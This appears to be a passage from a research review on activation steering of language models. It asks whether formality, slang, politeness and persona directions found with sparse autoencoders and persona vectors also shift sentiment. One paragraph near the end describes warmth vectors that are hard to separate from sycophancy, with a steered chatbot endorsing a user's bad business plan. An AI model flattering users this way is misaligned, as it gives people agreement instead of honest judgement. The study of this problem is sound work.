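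The experiments did not measure sentiment. The closest measure in the formality experiment was whether the tone suited the context, and an enthusiastic answer and a critical one could both score well on that. A separate experiment measured toxicity, which also differs from sentiment because a harsh review need not be toxic. The formality score may depend partly on sentiment, because the instructions associate formal language with "an objective tone" and informal language with a subjective one. An answer could therefore lose points for formality by expressing a stronger opinion in equally formal words.

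## Sparse autoencoder features for slang and informal register

Sparse autoencoders learn features without needing texts labeled formal or casual, but researchers still have to decide which of the many thousands of features concern style. They usually do this by comparing two sets of texts, and if the sets also differ in sentiment, researchers may pick sentiment features by mistake. This could happen in the most detailed study of informal register because it starts from slang, and a lot of slang is praise.

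### Ten features shared by English, Hebrew and Russian

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, asked whether a model represents slang separately in each language or shares one representation of informality across them. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open chat model from Google, using published SAEs with 131,072 features per layer. Native speakers listed words that have both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire", which is slang in "That movie was straight fire." The researchers collected 8,621 uses of 130 English, 18 Hebrew and 15 Russian words from sources such as film subtitles, forums and social media. Because the same words appear in both senses, a feature can't distinguish slang from literal uses just by responding to rare slang vocabulary.

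For each feature they computed

Δ = P(feature active | slang) − P(feature active | literal)

using only the tokens of the word itself. At layer 20, for example, feature 35440 was active on 59.9% of tokens in English slang uses and 7.8% in literal uses, a difference of 52.1 percentage points. The difference was 21.2 points in Hebrew and 27.5 in Russian.

The researchers then listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. Nine features at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 appeared on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven. Most slang features were still specific to one language. At layer 20, 210 features appeared on only one list.

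The shared features also point in somewhat similar directions. Their average cosine similarity with one another was 0.065 at layer 9 and 0.152 at layer 20, or 4.3 and 7.8 times the typical magnitude between a shared feature and a random one. Both values are far below 1, so the ten features are still mostly distinct, and one could track praise while another tracks casual wording.

The shuffling test shows that the shared features track the difference between slang and literal uses, but it doesn't show which part of that difference they track. If slang uses are more positive than literal ones in all three languages, features for positive sentiment would also pass the test.

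The control for vocabulary is also incomplete, because the researchers pooled all the words in a language before computing Δ. If "bomb" made up 12% of slang uses and 3% of literal ones, a feature that is active on every "bomb", whatever the sense, would have a Δ of 9 points, about the same as the weakest of the ten shared features. This could happen in more than one language, since "bomb" is among the five most common slang words in both the Hebrew and the Russian data. It can't explain the two strongest features, which average more than 30 points. Computing Δ for each word and then averaging would remove the problem.

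### Steering nine languages at once

To test whether the features affect what the model writes, Kialy and colleagues averaged the ten feature directions from layer 20 and scaled the result to length 1. They added multiples of this vector, from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal), while the model completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages. GPT-4o-mini scored each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

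In every language, formality fell as steering strength rose, with correlations from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. Six of the languages (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic) were not used to choose the features. Their mean formality fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal, with most of the change on the informal side. Random sets of ten features had almost no effect on formality in English or German, so the drop isn't just an effect of disturbing the activations.

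GPT-4o-mini's scores are more reliable in some languages than in others. Across 120 completions in four languages, they correlated with human ratings at 0.62, but the correlation was 0.80 for German, 0.77 for English, 0.47 for Hebrew and 0.37 for Russian. Nobody checked the scores for the other five languages. About a tenth of completions switched language, mostly to English.

The researchers treated text as coherent if its perplexity stayed low, but this test can miss repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that steered text can repeat phrases and still pass the usual checks, including one based on the text's probability under the unsteered model.

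Features outside the ten shared ones also control informality. Kialy and colleagues steered each source language with features that ranked highly in the other two but not in that language. At layer 20, the correlations were stronger than with the shared features, between −0.72 and −0.77.

These experiments are good evidence that SAE features can control formality. They leave open what happened to sentiment, which the researchers did not score.

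### How much of the slang is praise

When words like "fire" and "sick" are used as slang, their sentiment changes from neutral or negative to positive. Their literal senses refer to a disaster and an illness, but calling a film "straight fire" or saying that a car's new wheels "look sick" is praise.

The words that the features promote show a similar mixture. Researchers can find these words by multiplying a feature's direction by the output vector for each word in the vocabulary. The top words for feature 35440 include "dudes", "guys", "fellas" and "homie", which are informal but don't evaluate anything. Those for feature 93521 include "vibes" and "emojis", but also "coolest" and "awesome". About half of the shared features have readable lists, which include evaluative intensifiers and profanity. Outside the shared set, one feature chosen for its response to Russian slang promotes "amazing",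 "fantastic" and "good". None of these is slang, which suggests that comparing slang with literal uses picks up some features for praise.

But praise can't be the whole explanation, because a feature that responded only to praise would miss many of the slang uses in the data. The five most common slang words in the English data are "off", "man", "hit", "check" and "bad", and the first four often carry no evaluation. In Russian, the words for bomb, gun and fire, which are usually favourable as slang, make up 35% of slang uses. *Zhest'* (literally "tin") and *tresh* ("trash"), which are usually unfavourable, make up another 23%. Nearly all of these five Russian words express a strong reaction, so emotional intensity is a more plausible confound than positive sentiment.

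The published completions fit this reading. For the opening "In my opinion, the movie was", informal steering produced "so good" in English and phrases meaning "awesome" and "really fun" in Russian and Hebrew. All three are favourable, but the researchers chose them to illustrate slang, so they may not be typical. For "Yo, that party was", formal steering produced "a lot of fun" and informal steering produced "LIT last night!", which is also favourable but more enthusiastic.

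Most of the sentence openings invite an opinion, such as "The coffee from that shop tastes" or "The book I finished was", so anyone with the completions could score their sentiment and see whether it changes with steering strength. The scoring would need a graded scale, as for rewrites. Completions scored as neutral by default because they express no opinion, such as one that only describes the plot, would need to be counted separately from mild praise.

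### Crossing slang with sentiment

The study lacks a comparison in which slang and sentiment vary separately. This needs sentences with positive slang, negative slang, positive plain words and negative plain words. The table shows when a feature should be active under four explanations of what it represents:

| Sentence | Informality | Praise | Strong opinion | Slang praise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
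| "That film was fire." | active | active | active | active |
| "That film was trash." | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| "That film was superb." | inactive | active | active | inactive |
| "That film was dreadful." | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| "There was a fire in London." | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |

For a word like "fire", the existing data compares only the first and last rows, for which all four explanations make the same prediction. Their predictions differ for the three rows in between. The plain words need to be as strong as the slang, because comparing "fire" with "fairly good" would again confuse informality with intensity.

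Real features will probably respond to a mixture of these properties, so it is better to measure each effect than to look for a perfect match. The calculation is the same as for a balanced direction, but with the percentage of sentences on which the feature is active:

informality effect = ½ [(positive slang − positive plain) + (negative slang − negative plain)]

sentiment effect = ½ [(positive slang − negative slang) + (positive plain − negative plain)]

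Suppose a feature is active on 60% of positive slang, 20% of negative slang, 30% of positive plain words and 10% of negative plain words. Its informality effect is ½ (30 + 10) = 20 points and its sentiment effect is ½ (40 + 20) = 30 points. If it is also active on 5% of literal uses, and all the slang in the data is positive, its Δ is 60 − 5 = 55 points. That would put it above every feature in the English ranking, even though sentiment affects it more than informality does.

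Researchers could then build a steering vector only from features with a large effect on informality and almost none on sentiment. If this vector made text as casual as the original vector did without changing its sentiment, the two properties would be causally separable in this model, at least in the informal direction. If few features met both criteria, or the new vector no longer made text casual, that would suggest the model's informality features depend on sentiment. It would not prove this, since another SAE trained on the same activations might split them into different features.

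### Whether full separation makes sense

Kialy and colleagues do not claim to have isolated pure informality. They point out that the slang and literal uses of a word can differ in meaning, topic, affect and social stance as well as in register. They also argue that a strict separation of register from meaning "seems to be conceptually ill-posed", because speakers create a register partly through their choices of meaning and feeling. On this view, casual language with all feeling removed would no longer be casual.

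This is convincing for the intensity of sentiment. "LIT" is informal partly because it is emphatic, and a reviewer who used equally emphatic words throughout would soon stop sounding formal. No experiment can exactly separate the informality of "LIT" from its enthusiasm.

Informality seems much easier to separate from polarity than from enthusiasm, because people can praise or condemn a film in either casual or formal English. An experiment can therefore test whether informal steering turns criticism into praise, even if informality and enthusiasm have no clear boundary. For the developer of a casual chatbot, some extra enthusiasm may be unavoidable, but a change in the chatbot's verdict is a side effect.

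### Features for literary and academic style

In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) tried to control for emotion while searching for literary features in Llama 3.1 8B and in the same Gemma model and layer that Kialy and colleagues used. One of their targets was defamiliarisation, the technique of describing familiar things as if they were strange. They wrote 12 pairs of passages with the same content, used the technique in only one passage of each pair, and kept explicit emotion words out of both. They found a Llama feature that produced the style when they steered with it. Their method controls for emotional vocabulary better than Kialy and colleagues' does, but it doesn't balance sentiment, because a passage can be gloomy without naming an emotion.

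Presa and Oliveira also found a feature in each model for "show, don't tell", the advice to convey emotion through sensations and gestures instead of naming it. They generated 60 scenes with and without this instruction and looked for the feature whose activity rose most. When they steered Gemma with it, a scene about a couple breaking up over dinner began "The clink of silverware against bone china" and contained no emotion words. In Llama, steering changed the style but also made the mood darker. The unsteered scene took place in a bistro with "warm ambiance", whereas in the steered one the evening air clung to the windows "like a damp shroud" and cast "a melancholy veil", which also names an emotion. This is a single example and may not be typical, but style and sentiment may well be inseparable when a style is defined by how it conveys emotion.

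Academic writing offers better evidence that style is separate from sentiment. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model in the same family, to tell human peer reviews from AI-generated ones. Another language model wrote a short label for each feature. Two features typical of human reviews are clearly stylistic. One, for "I" at the start of a sentence, was active in 78,205 human reviews and 10,209 AI reviews. The other, for "seem" or "seems" in statements of opinion, was active in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 AI reviews.

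Some features had labels about evaluation instead. One version of the detector had one feature for commas and another labelled "positive feedback or evaluation terms". To test the labels, Dugan and colleagues had Google's Gemini rewrite reviews and other texts to remove one labelled feature at a time. They measured the shifts on a scale where 1 is a feature's typical activity. In the version of the detector where the targeted features changed most, those features shifted by an average of 0.74 in peer reviews, and the other active features shifted by 0.14. A rewrite can therefore change one aspect of the wording while leaving most others nearly the same.

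A change in sentiment could still barely affect the average for the other features. If 50 other features are active in a review and the rewrite removes the only one for praise, the average rises by just 0.02. Showing that removing "seem" leaves the reviewer's opinion unchanged would require separate results for the evaluation features, because removing a hedge might well strengthen that opinion.

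A single feature can reflect both style and sentiment. A feature for the word "thorough" is one of the strongest signs that Llama wrote a review. It is active in 79,708 AI reviews and 9,606 human ones. Using the word often is a habit of style, but a reviewer who calls an experiment thorough is usually praising it.

A test of what a feature represents can fail to separate it from sentiment. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on a model for writing novels, measures how much a feature makes the model prefer one word to another, as a difference in logits (the scores that a model converts into word probabilities). A feature labelled as high-stakes conflict favoured "conflict" over "peace" by 1.42 and "danger" over "comfort" by 0.91. In both pairs the favoured word is also the more negative one, so a feature for negative sentiment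 could pass the same test. The group of features closest to a pure manner of writing, a broad explanatory style, favoured the expected word in only 53% of 216 cases, with an average effect of 0.016. Choosing between two words may be a poor test of a style that extends over whole paragraphs.

### What a feature's label establishes

Steering with a feature does not always have the effect its label suggests. Presa and Oliveira found a Llama feature whose top words were ones such as "comedy" and "comedian", and a language model rated its purity 10 out of 10. When they steered with it, judges classified two of the three outputs as embarrassment. Another feature promoted vague words such as "atmospheric" and "impact", but steering with it produced awe in all three outputs.

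The effect can also change with steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it whose label referred to comparisons with humans and to disclaimers that the model is an AI without feelings. They steered the model against this feature and asked it questions such as what fascinated it. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. Nothing in the label suggested the change in voice. The text was as varied as normal, so the new voice wasn't a symptom of breakdown. A feature labelled "informal" could likewise shift sentiment at one strength but not at another, so a test for side effects needs several strengths.

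Dugan and colleagues warn that feature labels tend to be too broad, and automatic accuracy checks can miss this. If a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the labelling model will probably call it a feature for "Tom", and the label will get a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of the features they examined had almost perfect labels, and the rest had this fault to varying degrees. Similarly, a feature for slang praise could be labelled "slang" if all the slang in the test texts was favourable. Only texts with unfavourable slang would reveal the mistake.

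## Politeness, warmth and persona voice as directions

Warmth, politeness and a character's voice are the styles most likely to overlap with sentiment, because some of the attitude is part of the style itself. A slang feature, by contrast, may contain praise only because of the texts that researchers happened to collect. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with persona vectors. Steering one trait often changes others, even when their vectors are perpendicular. These experiments score personality traits rather than sentiment, so they provide only indirect evidence about sentiment.

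### How to extract a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2025. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used it to compute vectors for the high and low ends of the "Big Five", the dimensions that psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). For each trait, the method has four steps:

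1. A language model reads a description of the trait. It writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that either call for the trait or suppress it), 40 questions that invite the trait, and a guide for scoring it from 0 to 100.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. The researchers compute the difference of means between the two sets of answers.
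4. They steer with the result at several layers, have an LLM judge score answers to the remaining questions, and keep the layer that works best.

As with Xu and Sheng's style vectors, topic largely cancels, but everything else the prompts change stays in the vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) computes vectors for 53 traits and defines "impolite" as "bluntness, irritation, or social disregard over tact and warmth". A model that follows such a prompt will be more direct, but it will also sound annoyed and show less regard for the other person. One of the questions is about what to say to a roommate who ate food with someone else's name on it, so the answer may include a complaint as well as rudeness.

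The resulting vector raised the impoliteness score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 41 points out of 100, the second-largest gain of any trait. But Zeng and colleagues did not score bluntness and hostility separately. Isolating politeness would require prompts for polite complaints, rude complaints, polite praise and rude praise.

In an example from Feng and colleagues, steering changes several properties at once. A trade association invites the owner of a food truck to join, and the model has to answer as an owner who is overwhelmed but still respectful. Without steering, it thanks the association and says that joining "sounds great". With steering, it starts with "Yeah, yeah, I hear you", says that joining "sounds nice" but that it is swamped, and complains about the health inspector. The second answer is more casual, less polite and less favourable to the offer. It suits the scene better,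 as intended, but someone who wanted only a casual voice would also have got a less favourable response to the offer.

### Perpendicular vectors that still interfere

Feng and colleagues describe their trait vectors as approximately perpendicular. To test whether two of them act independently, they steered a model towards "outgoing" at a fixed strength and varied the strength of steering towards "compassionate" from −1 to 2. The model's agreeableness score rose from 85 to 98 out of 100, while its extraversion score rose only from 84 to 86.

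Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found much larger side effects in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They computed Big Five directions from texts labelled high or low on each trait, then adjusted the directions until every pair was perpendicular. After steering each model both towards and away from a trait, they had GPT-4o-mini score all five traits from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference between the two scores for Llama, so the largest possible value is 4:

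| Steered trait | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 2.9 | −1.1 | 2.6 | −2.0 |
| Extraversion | 1.9 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.4 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −3.1 | 3.3 |

Steering with the perpendicular openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. The original, overlapping vectors had side effects of similar size, so making the vectors perpendicular did little to reduce them. It also made the text less fluent.

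Geometry partly explains this. Suppose two vectors are 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5). The adjustment turns each by 15° to bring them to 90°. Each new vector then has a cosine of cos 15° = 0.97 with the old one, so it should have nearly the same effects. In the experiment, the adjusted vectors kept between 83% and 94% of their original signal. Bhandari and colleagues also tried correcting the vectors one after another, which changes the later ones more. Steering towards conscientiousness or extraversion then lowered that trait by about 3 points.

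*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports the same gap between geometry and behaviour in three model families, where removing the overlap between vectors barely changed what the models wrote. It also reports that the overlap depends on the list of traits. Vectors for the Big Five were nearly perpendicular, but those for a looser collection of traits overlapped considerably.

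The overlap between trait directions varies with the method, even for the same set of traits. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found little overlap among Big Five directions fitted by regression, whereas *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports strong overlap between extraversion and openness. Overlap also varies with the layer. In *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for the same two tones could be aligned at one layer and opposed at another.

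Zeng and colleagues tested pairs of traits by adding both vectors at full strength. Of 171 pairs, 64 combined well, and in 40 the traits weakened each other. The pairs that weakened each other had a higher average cosine similarity, 0.24 against 0.13 for those that combined well. They included angry with evil and evil with sarcastic, which one might expect to combine well. Adding two similar vectors may steer the model too strongly and damage the text, but this is a guess without a test at lower strengths.

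Why Feng and colleagues found so little interference is harder to explain. They tested one pair of traits, varied only one of the two, and started with extraversion already raised from 45 to about 85. The model's default compassion score was also 91, which left little room for an increase. Pushing a chatbot towards warmth may have few side effects because it changes little overall, so a fair test should push both towards and away from warmth.

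The judge may also have exaggerated the interference that Bhandari and colleagues measured. If GPT-4o-mini scores friendly answers higher on every desirable trait, all those traits will seem to rise when only friendliness has changed. Human experts agreed closely with the judge in Feng and colleagues' study, but people are prone to this halo effect too. Scoring answers written to express only one trait each would show how large the effect is.

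### Whether a good–bad component links the traits

People usually consider openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness desirable and neuroticism undesirable. Perhaps every vector partly moves the model between a good character and a bad one, which would explain most of the signs in the Llama table. Feng and colleagues found a positive cosine between "nervous" and "careless", which they attribute to texts that describe anxious people as inattentive. But both traits are undesirable, so a good–bad component would also make the cosine positive.

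One shared component can't explain the whole table, however. If it did, each trait would have a single number d for how much of the component it contains, and the link between traits 1 and 2 would be d₁d₂. For any three traits, the product of the links would be

(d₁d₂)(d₁d₃)(d₂d₃) = (d₁d₂d₃)²

which is never negative. Among three traits there could be no negative links or two, but not one or three. In Llama, agreeableness rises with both conscientiousness and extraversion, but steering towards conscientiousness lowers extraversion, and steering towards extraversion slightly lowers conscientiousness. That is exactly one negative link. Conscientiousness and extraversion moved in opposite directions in all five of the ways in which Bhandari and colleagues adjusted the vectors, so it is probably not noise. In Ministral the two rose together, so the exception depends on the model.

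Llama therefore needs at least one more shared component. It could be energy, since a conscientious answer is orderly and an extraverted one is lively. It could also be formality, because orderly prose tends to be more formal than lively prose. The existing scores can't distinguish these possibilities.

A better test would use pairs of words that describe the same behaviour favourably and unfavourably, such as "thrifty" and "stingy". Researchers could extract vectors for "spontaneous" and "careless", for "calm" and "unfeeling", and for "lively" and "loud". If the vectors share a good–bad component, the difference between the favourable and unfavourable vectors should point in roughly the same direction for each pair. Removing that direction from all the trait vectors would show how much of their overlap it explains.

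Even then, good character differs from positive sentiment, since a kind doctor may have to give bad news. The researchers would still have to compare the good–bad direction with a sentiment direction, such as that of Tigges and colleagues, and check whether steering along it changes the model's verdicts.

Warmth can be hard to separate from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the evidence. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) computed vectors for both traits. Each training example was meant to show only one of them, but almost none turned out warm without also being sycophantic, even after the vectors were made perpendicular. A chatbot steered with such a warmth vector might start to endorse a user's bad business plan. It would be easy to fill this gap with examples of warm disagreement, such as "I can see how much work you've put into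 this, but I don't think it will make money."

In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, a preliminary study of small Llama and Qwen models, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) found that the sycophancy vector was closest to extraversion, not agreeableness. Their definition of extraversion includes enthusiasm and energy, so both vectors may reflect an excited tone rather than a willingness to agree. Jain and colleagues want more varied language in their examples to reduce such overlap.

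### The default voice of a chatbot

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the default voice of three larger open models, the one they use when given no role, with 275 roles, from editor to ghost. For each role, they collected 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. An LLM judge identified the answers that expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a role vector. They then used PCA to find the main directions along which the roles differ.

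The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts are at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other, close to the default voice. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation in the default voice minus the average of the role vectors. Steering away from the default made the models more likely to take on other identities, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

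The roles and traits with the highest and lowest cosines to the default activation show what kind of voice it is:

| Model | Closest roles | Closest traits | Most distant traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
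| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

Register explains much of this, since a flippant or goofy person doesn't write like a reviewer. Warmth is less consistent across the models. Llama's default is close to "supportive" and "generous", but none of Gemma's closest traits is clearly warm, and "romantic" is among its most distant. The axis seems to follow mainly a measured, earnest manner, with some warmth in Qwen and more in Llama. It doesn't look like a sentiment axis, because reviewers and evaluators condemn things as well as praise them.

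Some other components come closer to register or warmth alone. Gemma's second component runs from informal roles, such as bartender and podcaster, to systematic ones, such as theorist and summarizer. Qwen's third runs from empathetic roles, such as caregiver, to blunt ones, such as hacker. Each model's components are uncorrelated across its roles by construction, so roles differ in formality or empathy in ways that the first component doesn't capture. However, Lu and colleagues offer these labels loosely. Researchers could get a firmer answer by having people rate all 240 traits in the study for formality, warmth and desirability, then checking which ratings best predict a trait's position on the axis.

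The models also drifted along the axis, away from the default voice, when simulated users described their distress. Questions about a model's own nature had the same effect, so negative sentiment can't be the only cause.

### Three attention heads for six personas

Researchers usually add a persona vector to the full activation, which combines the outputs of all the earlier parts of the network. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts where a persona first appears, using six traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a persona of chronic helplessness. The persona vector changed direction sharply at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and at layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, then stayed almost the same through the final layer.

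The turn came from attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, whose outputs add up. Let aᵢ be the difference that the persona makes to the output of head i, and let a be the sum of these differences over all heads. Izawa and colleagues scored each head by

sᵢ = aᵢ · a

The scores add up to a · a, the squared length of the whole attention vector, so each score measures how much one head contributes to it. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all six traits.

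With a persona prompt in place, switching off the top heads in layer 20 of Qwen and two other layers sharply weakened the persona but left the text coherent. Switching off random heads had no such effect. Steering only the three heads also did less damage than steering the full activation. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen to be more humorous and counted only settings with a coherence score of at least 80 out of 100. The highest average humour score was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the full activation. The three heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models.

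This makes persona steering cleaner, but it doesn't separate style from emotional tone. The same heads are used for cheerful, helpless and malicious personas, so they aren't tied to one mood. But each head's output is a vector with many coordinates, which can encode wording and mood together. Izawa and colleagues call them "Style Modulation Heads", a name the evidence doesn't fully support, because every persona they tested includes an attitude or a way of behaving. A better test would steer only formality through these heads and score the sentiment of the output. In two larger models, such heads were spread over several layers, so the finding of three heads in one layer may not hold in general.

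### Politeness marked by grammar

English speakers are polite largely through their choice of words, which makes it hard to change politeness without changing feeling. Japanese also marks politeness in its grammar. These four sentences say that a bowl of ramen tastes good or bad:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Kono rāmen wa oishii. | Kono rāmen wa mazui. |
| Polite | Kono rāmen wa oishii desu. | Kono rāmen wa mazui desu. |

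The polite versions add only *desu*, and the verdict stays the same. Korean verb endings allow similar pairs. These pairs match much more closely than the English laptop messages, but they cover only distant politeness, not the warm kind. They also cover only part of each language's politeness system, since both languages have separate polite words for some things, such as "home", as *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors* (2023) points out.

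*SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes an English-to-Korean translator that controls grammatical politeness by adding a marker to each source sentence. In a small test, 43 of 50 sentences kept exactly the same meaning when the politeness setting changed. The other seven show that changing even grammatical politeness can affect meaning in practice, but the test doesn't show whether any favorable or unfavorable judgment changed.

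Florian Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, looked for Japanese honorifics in the activations of TinySwallow-1.5B, a small bilingual model. Each of 56 items had two scenarios that called for different levels of politeness, such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager. A probe on the last token before the answer distinguished the scenarios with 96% accuracy, compared with 95% for a difference of means and 64% for a random direction. Because the probe works before the model has written anything, it may detect the social situation rather than the polite forms.

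The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker. Florian Braun reports that the model's preferred wording switched with the scenario in 52 of 56 items (93%). But the model preferred the correct wording in only 31 items under one scenario and 19 under the other. Those counts are inconsistent with 52 reversals, so the 93% may include items in which the preference shifted without reversing. The model seems to respond to the scenario but often prefers the wrong wording.

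A probe can mislead, as it did with indirect refusals such as trailing off after *chotto* ("a little"). Accuracy was again 95%, but the reported switching rate was only 43%. The two scenarios differed in more than politeness, and the indirect answers were longer than the direct ones. The study describes how to steer with the honorific direction but doesn't try it, and it doesn't score sentiment.

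Researchers could do both with pairs like the ramen sentences. They could compute a balanced politeness direction from the pairs, steer with it while the model reviews restaurants, and score the sentiment of the reviews. Matched grammar would keep sentiment out of the direction, but steering could still change the sentiment of the reviews. A polite Japanese speaker would rarely tell a cook that the ramen is *mazui desu*, and a model that has learned this habit might replace a blunt verdict with a vague one.

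## What else changes when one style is steered

Most steering experiments score only the intended style and perhaps fluency, so they don't show whether sentiment also changed. A few studies also score properties they did not target. One of them steers formality and scores sentiment. The others show how common side effects are in general and how well researchers can predict or repair them.

### Changing the tone and keeping the verdict

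Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They took 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o described both outcomes in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, such as specialists and children, which gave 3,536 texts. In the complaint about the restaurant, GPT-4o wrote that the notice was "inadequately communicated" in the formal version and "We got a confusing message" in the casual one.

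This design keeps sentiment balanced across tones. For each event and tone, Du and colleagues subtracted the activation for the negative text from the activation for the positive one. They averaged these differences over all events, tones and audiences to get a shared sentiment direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference on new events, pooled over the four tones, had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with that direction.

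Because this average pools the tones, it can't show whether formal and casual texts share one sentiment direction. Du and colleagues therefore removed the shared direction from each difference and found that the remainder still depended on tone. A simple classifier identified the tone of new pairs from the remainder, with accuracy 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of runs with shuffled labels.

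The gap between praise and criticism thus varies with tone. For formal and casual texts, the variation is

(formal positive − formal negative) − (casual positive − casual negative)

Rearranging the terms gives (formal positive − casual positive) − (formal negative − casual negative), which would test whether formal writing softens sentiment. If the model just added formality to sentiment, the result would be zero. But the accuracy figures cover all four tones, and "enthusiastic" and "restrained" differ mainly in emotional intensity, so those two may account for much of the accuracy. Vocabulary may account for some of the rest, since a formal critic writes "inadequately" where a casual one writes "confusing".

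Du and colleagues then steered Llama with tone components from which they had removed the shared sentiment direction. The steered texts won 92.8% of blind comparisons on the target tone, and 98.7% of the outputs had the requested polarity. At least in this model, a developer who removes the shared sentiment direction can therefore change the tone substantially and almost never reverse the polarity.

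The result is less informative about ordinary formality steering. The researchers had removed the main sentiment direction, whereas a plain difference of means may still contain sentiment. The model also had a target polarity, which would counteract a drift towards praise or criticism. A chatbot forming its own opinion of a product has no such target. A polarity score would also miss praise that became weaker but stayed positive.

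Nobody seems to have published the reverse experiment, which would steer sentiment and score formality. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) generated texts that could be used for it. The paper steers three models in 11 languages with sentiment directions derived from word lists. Gemma-3's mostly neutral text became almost entirely positive or negative as intended, and the effect was weaker in Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2. The reported success rates are for sentiment, but scoring the same texts for formality would take little extra work. The results could differ from what Du and colleagues found, because side effects often depend on which of two properties a researcher steers.

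### Thirteen style instructions

Developers usually set a chatbot's style with an instruction such as "be friendly", not by changing its activations. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, measured what else such instructions change. They surveyed 125 papers on conversational agents and picked 13 common style words: helpful, empathetic, friendly, expert, engaging, informative, curious, polite, caring, efficient, impartial, outgoing and professional. The list doesn't include formality or sentiment, but "professional" comes closest to formality, and "friendly" and "caring" involve warmth.

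Eight models answered 100 everyday remarks and 100 requests for help with tasks, with and without each instruction. Longer answers can seem more expert or helpful, so Cho and colleagues measured the average length of each model's plain answers to each message, then asked for about that many words every time. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each styled answer with a plain one and chose which was more professional, which was more polite, and so on for all 13 words. A win rate of 50% means the instruction made no difference to that property.

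The win rate for properties the instruction didn't mention differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 points. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to be friendly in everyday conversation, its answers beat the plain ones on "professional" only 37.6% of the time. Other models changed far more, with Qwen3.5-27B at 9% on a second set of messages.

These effects are hard to predict from the words themselves. Cho and colleagues found that the similarity of the 13 words in a text embedding explained only 12.9% of the variance in win rates. The effects also depended on direction. In everyday conversation, asking for helpful answers made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing answers made them less helpful.

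Cho and colleagues compared the wording of 500 pairs of answers from Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, to see how "friendly" reduces "professional". The friendly answers added "wonderful", "great" and "lovely", along with good wishes and follow-up questions. In 62% of pairs, only the friendly answer had an exclamation mark.

The judge found the friendly answer less professional in 87% of pairs. The published counts imply a rate of about 94% when the friendly answer had an added exclamation mark and about 76% when it didn't, so punctuation explains at most part of the result.

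All three added adjectives are words of praise, so they matter for sentiment. Asking a model to be friendly seems to make it speak more favourably as well as more warmly, although it may call the user's holiday plans "wonderful" without changing its opinion of a product. Cho and colleagues did not score sentiment, so the size of this effect is unknown.

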